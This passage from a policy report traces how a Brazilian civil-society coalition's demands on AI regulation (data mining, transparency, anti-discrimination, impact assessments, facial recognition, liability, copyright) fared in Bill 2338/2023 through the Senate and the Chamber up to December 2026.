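The coalition argued that copyright protects how an author expresses something, not the facts or information in a work. A program that extracts patterns from a thousand photographs does not publish or sell them, so in the coalition's view it takes nothing that belongs to the photographers. The coalition added that the EU and Japan already had exceptions for data mining, and cited a 2022 study that ranked Brazil's law among the world's most restrictive. It asked for an exception at least for research, development and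 innovation, worded to cover images and other works as well as texts.

This fits the coalition's membership, which included Creative Commons Brasil, Wiki Movimento Brasil and several free-software groups. The coalition said without qualification that mining does authors no harm. The argument is strong for a case like Nakaya's but weaker where a system learns from songs or articles to produce new ones, because the new works can compete with the originals even if the system never copies them.

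Article 42 adopts the exception, with more protection for authors. It allows research and journalism organisations, museums, archives and libraries to mine works of any kind, provided they do not simply reproduce the works, unreasonably damage the owners' economic interests or compete with the works' normal exploitation. Others may mine works for analysis under the same conditions if they also obtained access lawfully and do not communicate the works to the public. Personal data remain subject to the LGPD, as the coalition had wanted.

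The list of beneficiaries in Article 42 suggests another source. At the June seminar, Pat Aufderheide, an American communication scholar, asked for an exception that would serve academics, investigative journalists and museum curators. The article is closer to her request than to the coalition's wording.

### Transparency, explanation and human review

The coalition wanted binding transparency duties instead of self-regulation. It compared the situation with the 1990 consumer code, which many businesses resisted at first. The code led companies to set up customer services and put better information on their products, and the coalition said nobody now questioned the change.

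Article 7 of the draft law entitles people to know in advance that they are dealing with an AI system, what it does and how it may affect them. Under Article 8, they can ask for an explanation of a decision, including the main factors behind it, and must receive it free of charge within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. Articles 9 and 10 let them contest decisions that significantly affect them and ask for a person to review the result. If human review is demonstrably impossible, the operator must find another effective way to reconsider the decision. Article 11 requires a human to make the final decision where a mistake could endanger life or be hard to reverse.

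The right to human review goes beyond the LGPD, which lets people ask for a review of an automated decision but does not require a human to do it, so the LGPD cannot be the only source of these articles. They could also have drawn on European data protection law or on the many other speakers who raised the subject.

Article 9 also lets people challenge decisions based on unreasonable inferences. Laranjeira had asked for this at the hearings, although it is not in the written submission. The idea was already familiar to data protection scholars, several of whom sat on the commission.

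The draft gave the coalition less than it had asked for on two points. The coalition had asked for rules to strengthen informed consent, and the draft has none. It had also said that intellectual property should not hinder transparency, but Article 20 protects trade secrets when companies explain high-risk systems.

### Anti-racism

The coalition asked for anti-racism to be a legal test of validity for developing, funding and using AI. It accepted that an abstract rule would not guide programmers' daily work, but said the law's principles would be unacceptable without such a commitment.

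The draft law takes definitions from the Inter-American convention against racism, which both Rená and the submission had cited, but it does not use the term anti-racism in any article. Article 4 defines discrimination by its purpose *or effect*, and includes indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a group. Article 12 forbids the use of systems that may discriminate in these ways, unless the difference in treatment has a reasonable and legitimate justification.

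In practice, the draft law's ban on discrimination works much like a test of validity, since nobody may lawfully use a system that fails it. But the coalition wanted AI to actively counter racial inequality, which the ban does not require. Article 20 goes a little further for high-risk systems and calls for inclusive development teams and measures against structural bias.

The draft's use of the convention's definitions is a more promising sign of the coalition's influence than the bans, because the definitions do not come from the European proposal. The commission's explanatory statement confirms that they came from the convention and calls racism central to Brazil's inequalities, but it does not say who suggested using them. Brazil had adopted the convention by decree that January, so the jurists would likely have known about it without the coalition.

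### Impact assessments

The coalition recommended an impact assessment at five points: when design of a system begins, when development ends, after any substantial change, before an organisation buys or uses the system, and periodically afterwards. It wanted affected groups, academics and civil society to take part from the first stage, and outside experts to help where the risks were greater. It warned that an assessment involving only a company's own specialists would become the kind of technocracy it was supposed to prevent.

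The draft law requires every provider to make a preliminary risk classification before a system goes into use. High-risk systems then need a full impact assessment, which Article 25 describes as a continuous process throughout the system's life. This arguably covers all five moments, but less definitely. For instance, a substantial change to a system would not automatically require a new assessment.

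The rules on participation are rather odd. Under Article 24, the authority may, but need not, require affected groups to take part in an assessment, while Article 25 makes public participation compulsory, even if simplified, when a company updates one. People might therefore have no say until the system was already in use. Public bodies, however, would have to hold a consultation before using a high-risk system.

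The draft law came closer to the coalition's demands on publication. Companies must publish the conclusions of their assessments, except for trade secrets, an exception the coalition had accepted. The authority must keep these conclusions in a public database. Data Privacy Brasil's researchers had helped the subgroup on this subject, so the coalition's ideas could have reached the draft without its written submission.

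### The regulator

The coalition was least certain about who should enforce the law. It observed that every recent attempt to regulate technology had led to calls for a dedicated authority, and questioned whether creating a new one each time was effective. But it also asked whether the law's obligations would go unenforced without an independent body that had its own budget. It left both questions open, whereas Laranjeira had argued at the hearings for a central regulator.

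Article 32 requires the government to designate an authority, and Article 33 makes it the central body for applying the law. The government could choose an existing agency, which deals with the first worry, but the draft does not guarantee the authority's independence or budget, so the second remains. Mendes told her colleagues on 1 December that somebody had to receive the impact assessments, update the list of high-risk uses and check that companies complied. Most companies and industry associations had opposed a new authority.

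| Demand | Draft law of December 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban facial recognition in public spaces | Art. 15: conditions on police use | Partly adopted |
| Ban predictive policing | Art. 17: high risk | Not adopted |
| Ban autonomous weapons | No article | Not adopted |
| Ban emotion recognition | Art. 7: notice only | Not adopted |
| Ban social scoring | Art. 14: public authorities only | Partly adopted |
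| Let the regulator add bans | Art. 18 | Adopted |
| No general rule of fault-based liability | Arts. 27–29 | Adopted |
| Objective criteria for competition offences | No article | Not adopted |
| Binding transparency, explanation and human review | Arts. 7–11 | Adopted, with limits |
| Anti-racism as a test of validity | Arts. 4 and 12: ban on discrimination | Partly adopted |
| Impact assessments at five moments, with participation and publication | Arts. 22–26 and 43 | Partly adopted |
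| Exception for text and data mining | Art. 42 | Adopted |

### Where the commission's report cites the coalition

A provision in the draft law that matches one of the coalition's demands may have come from the EU proposal, the LGPD or another witness. A citation at least shows that the commission received the coalition's argument and that someone there thought it worth recording.

The commission's report cites the coalition by name on several subjects. It records the coalition's criticism of the bills' definition of AI and its warning about a law that only states principles. It also repeats the argument that a regulator under Bill 21/2020 would have nothing to enforce, and lists the coalition first among contributors who wanted to ban certain uses of AI.

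The report's summary of the hearings lists 12 speakers who wanted the law to contain more than principles, and four who preferred to keep it general. The commission followed the majority. Six of the 12 had ties to the coalition or its members: Laranjeira, Silva, Carlos Affonso of ITS Rio, Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, and André Lucas Fernandes and Raquel Saraiva of IP.rec.

Still, a citation in the report does not prove influence. The report summarises contributions from every sector, including the industry associations whose advice on the regulator the commission rejected. Even a citation and a matching provision together may not show influence. The report records LAPIN's request for the precautionary principle, and Article 3 includes precaution, but the commission had already put the principle in its work plan in March, before anyone had testified.

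Better evidence would be a statement that the commission wrote a particular article because of what the coalition had said, but the closest is a remark Mendes made on 1 December. After describing the banned uses, she recalled that the commission had received countless written contributions on the need for prohibitions, many from civil society. She did not name the coalition, and the EU proposal contained all three bans she had described.

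## From the commission's report to Bill 2338/2023

### Approval and delivery of the report

The commission approved its report on 1 December 2022, at a 48-minute meeting. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 10ª Reunião da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, the chair, said the text reflected the consensus, or at least the average, of the opinions the commission had gathered. Laura Schertel Mendes, the rapporteur, said each of the five subgroups had proposed chapters of the draft law. She also recommended reading the written contributions and called their breadth and depth impressive.

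The commissioners met for the last time on 6 December, shortly before they took the report to Rodrigo Pacheco. The report ran to more than 900 pages, most of which recorded what the commission had heard and read. Thiago Sombra called the draft law a starting point that Congress would have to discuss again and change.

According to the Senado Federal transcript, Cueva said the members had voiced their opinions intensely in internal meetings but very little in public ones, and another commissioner, Claudia Lima Marques, said much the same. The commissioners settled the wording mostly out of public view, so the transcripts of their open meetings rarely show who proposed or resisted an article.

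### The bill as filed

Pacheco filed Bill 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023, five months after he received the report. The Senate announced on 12 May that it would analyse the bill, as DataGuidance's *Brazil* (2023) reported.

The bill has the same 45 articles as the draft law, in the same order and with almost the same wording. Article 15 still sets the conditions for facial recognition by the police, Article 27 still contains the two levels of liability, and Article 42 still allows text and data mining. The coalition therefore neither gained nor lost anything of substance between December and May.

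The main change was procedural. At the last meeting, Cueva had described the text as a draft substitute for the three bills already before the Senate, but Pacheco filed it as a new bill under his own name.

### Why a new Senate bill mattered

When one house of Brazil's Congress passes a bill, Article 65 of the Constitution requires the other house to review it in a single round of debate and voting. If the second house approves the text unchanged, the bill goes to the president for signature. If it rejects the bill, Congress shelves it. If it amends the bill, the text returns to the first house, which accepts or rejects the changes.

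A substitute for Bill 21/2020 would therefore have gone back to the Chamber for the final decision. Deputies had passed their own version by a huge majority and might well have restored it, and the Senate could not have stopped them.

Bill 2338/2023 began in the Senate, which reverses the positions of the two houses. If deputies weaken the bill, senators can reject their amendments and send the Senate's version to the president. According to the Senado Federal transcript, a speaker at a Senate committee meeting described this route and predicted that the Chamber would certainly modify such a complex text and have to send it back.

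The Senate's advantage has limits. The Chamber can still reject the whole bill or not vote on it. When an amended bill comes back, senators can only choose between the two versions, so they cannot write new provisions to settle a disagreement. The president can also veto parts of the final text. Pacheco may have had other reasons for filing a new bill, such as the awkwardness of merging three others, but doing so gave the Senate more control over the result.

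Senators were still considering Bill 21/2020 in 2024. A committee agenda from that year, read out in a transcript from Senado Federal, lists it among seven bills under consideration together with Bill 2338/2023. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright in Brazil in 2025* (2025) describes the bill as "summarily discarded" when it reached the Senate, which is too strong. The agenda also includes Bill 5691/2019 on a national AI policy, which the coalition had asked the commission to consider in April 2022. Senators eventually brought that bill into the process, long after the jurists had finished.

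### The Senate committee and the vote of December 2024

In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee on AI (CTIA) to examine the bills. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Senator Eduardo Gomes was the rapporteur. Gomes had also been the rapporteur for the earlier bills, and Mendes had thanked him as one of the people who conceived the commission of jurists.

The committee planned to vote in July 2024, but Viana postponed it. Gomes presented a new version on 28 November and said that it balanced fundamental rights with the conditions for technological development, according to Brasil de Fato. Data Privacy Brasil, a coalition member, objected in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* that Gomes had removed protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs, at the request of the National Confederation of Industry. An article in Brasil de Fato accused the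 government of helping to dismantle the bill only days after President Lula had called for AI governance at the G20.

The committee then approved the bill on 5 December, after a deal between the government and the opposition. To secure the deal, Gomes dropped some passages during a dispute over whether the law should require AI systems to respect the integrity of information and combat disinformation. The committee used a *symbolic vote*, in which, as Brasil de Fato explained, members who have reached an agreement do not register individual votes. The result therefore does not show which senators supported each part of the compromise.

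The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December. The Senado Federal's record of the bill shows that senators were still trying to change it that day. The committee's substitute was amendment 199, and the numbering had reached 244 by the day of the vote. Party leaders also requested a special debate. *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (Brasil de Fato, 2024) reported that the approved text then went to the Chamber.

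### Facial recognition

The Senate's text moves real-time facial recognition in public spaces into prohibited uses. On its face, this is closer than the commission's draft to what the coalition wanted in 2022. The ban applies outside policing too, so it would cover a shopping centre that identified visitors as they walked in. It also covers developing such systems, as the coalition and other groups had requested in 2024.

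However, the police have four exceptions:

- They can use the technology in a criminal investigation if a judge authorises it beforehand, there are reasonable signs of the suspect's involvement, no other means of proof is available and the offence is not a minor one.
- They can search for victims of crime and missing people, or respond to a serious and imminent threat to someone's life or safety.
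- They can use it for a crime in progress that carries a sentence of more than two years, provided they inform a judge immediately.
- They can recapture fugitives and carry out arrest warrants and other restrictions that a court has ordered.

The third exception solves a practical problem in the commission's draft, which seemed to require a judge's authorisation even while a crime was in progress. The fourth is new and could matter more than the others, because police in cities such as Salvador and São Paulo already use facial recognition to look for people with outstanding warrants. There are always many such people, so a city could justify running its cameras all the time.

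The Senate also removed the requirement for a separate federal law, so the police could rely on the exceptions as soon as the relevant part of the AI law took effect. The coalition would thus lose the moratorium in the commission's draft.

The coalition argued in 2025 that the exceptions would legalise much existing police practice. This criticism therefore applies more strongly to the Senate's text than it would have to the commission's. The exception for warrants is the clearest example.

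### Liability

The Senate's text drops the commission's two-level rule, with strict liability for high-risk systems, and leaves liability to existing law. The consumer code applies to consumers, while the Civil Code and any special laws apply to everyone else. To decide which liability rule applies, a court must consider how autonomous and risky the system is, who the parties are, and whether they already have their own liability regime.

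The text still requires a judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position to make their case, or if the way the system works would make it excessively hard for them to do so. The company would then have to disprove the claim. This would help a patient who cannot examine how a diagnostic tool works, although the patient would first have to persuade the judge that one of the two conditions applied.

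Consumers lose little from the change, because they keep the consumer code's strict liability. It most affects people who were never customers, such as a job applicant whom an employer's screening software wrongly rejects. The commission classed recruitment systems as high-risk, so under its draft the applicant would not have had to prove fault. Under the Senate's text, the applicant might first need to argue about which rule applies. The Civil Code imposes strict liability for activities that are inherently risky to others, but a court would have to decide that the software qualified.

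The Senate's text meets the coalition's main 2022 demands on liability, since it preserves the consumer code and avoids a general rule of fault-based liability. The coalition's view of losing the commission's stronger rule is less clear. Its written submission did not ask for strict liability in every high-risk case, so the coalition could accept the Senate's text without contradicting itself. The Senate's text is further than the commission's from Paulo Rená's proposal at the hearings, which was strict liability for all companies.

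### Copyrighted works used for training

The copyright provisions changed most. According to Souza and Schirru, the commission's draft dealt mainly with text and data mining, and revisions in 2024 added transparency, an opt-out for rights holders and payment. Article 42 of the original bill would have let companies mine works without permission on certain conditions.

The Senate's text keeps a free exception for bodies such as research institutions, museums, archives and libraries, provided they have no commercial purpose. It adds requirements that commercial developers publish a summary of the protected works they used, respect a rights holder's decision to exclude a work, and pay for the works they use in systems they sell. Kluwer Copyright Blog identifies this payment scheme as the basis of the new copyright chapter.

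Creators campaigned hard for these provisions. They wrote open letters to senators, and the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat attended committee sessions, according to *Creators Celebrate Brazil's Senate Approval of AI Bill* by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies. Senator Marcos Rogério tried to remove copyright from the bill, arguing that the subject was too complex and needed more analysis, according to Data Privacy Brasil, but the chapter survived the vote.

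The Senate's exception is narrower than the one the coalition wanted in 2022. It would protect the coalition's main example, Helder Nakaya's work on parasites, if a research institution did the mining without a commercial purpose. A company that trained a similar system to sell to clinics would have to pay for the photographs.

The coalition had good reasons to reconsider, but it is not clear that it did. It sent its submission five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it was thinking of software that recognises patterns in images, not of systems that produce songs or articles. But its free-software members had reason to defend a broad exception, so a shift in the wider debate is not enough to show that the coalition changed its mind.

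### The Chamber's hearings in 2025

Hugo Motta, the president of the Chamber, created a special committee for the bill in May 2025. He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur, and Luísa Canziani became the chair, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*. Canziani had written the Chamber's version of Bill 21/2020, which the new bill was meant to replace.

The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) counted speakers by sector at the hearings with outside participants, which excluded the first. The private sector accounted for 33.1% of speakers, government for 27.7%, civil society for 21.6%, and the technical and scientific community for 15%, leaving 2.6% outside these groups.

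Civil society's share was almost the same as in 2022, when it had about 21% of García and Venturini's entries. The larger changes were in government's share, which rose from 8%, and academia's, which fell from 41%. These comparisons are rough because the 2022 count included some people twice, and "technical and scientific community" may not cover the same people as "academia".

A count of speakers is also weak evidence of how much support each position had. A music publisher and an AI developer could both count as private sector while wanting opposite rules on copyright. The percentages also do not show who spoke for longest or whom the deputies found convincing. Data Privacy Brasil had sent the committee its own recommendations, *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), so it had a stake in the debate it was measuring, though this does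 not make its count wrong. Those recommendations cannot be taken as the position of the whole coalition.

### The bill at the end of 2026

The special committee expected to finish in 2025. Its timetable, set out in the Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), gave the rapporteur until 25 November to prepare a report and left the rest of November and December for debate and a vote. The Chamber was still working on the text the following June, when Motta postponed the vote. He said progress depended on talking to the Senate first (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026).

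Motta's caution makes sense under Article 65. Deputies have little reason to spend months on amendments that senators can reject, so an agreement in advance helps both houses. But the houses' leaders may then make the important compromises in private talks, which outside groups would find harder to follow than a public hearing.

In July the vote was postponed again, until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached. It was still there on 5 November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) discussed the bill's requirement that AI developers pay rights holders.

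As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports that the Chamber had voted on Bill 2338/2023 or returned it to the Senate, or that the president had signed it. The Chamber had just passed a different technology bill, which could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules, as The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reported on 4 December. The AI bill does not lapse if deputies fail to vote on it before the new Congress takes office in February 2027, because the Chamber's rules for shelving unfinished bills at the end of a legislature exempt those that came from the Senate.
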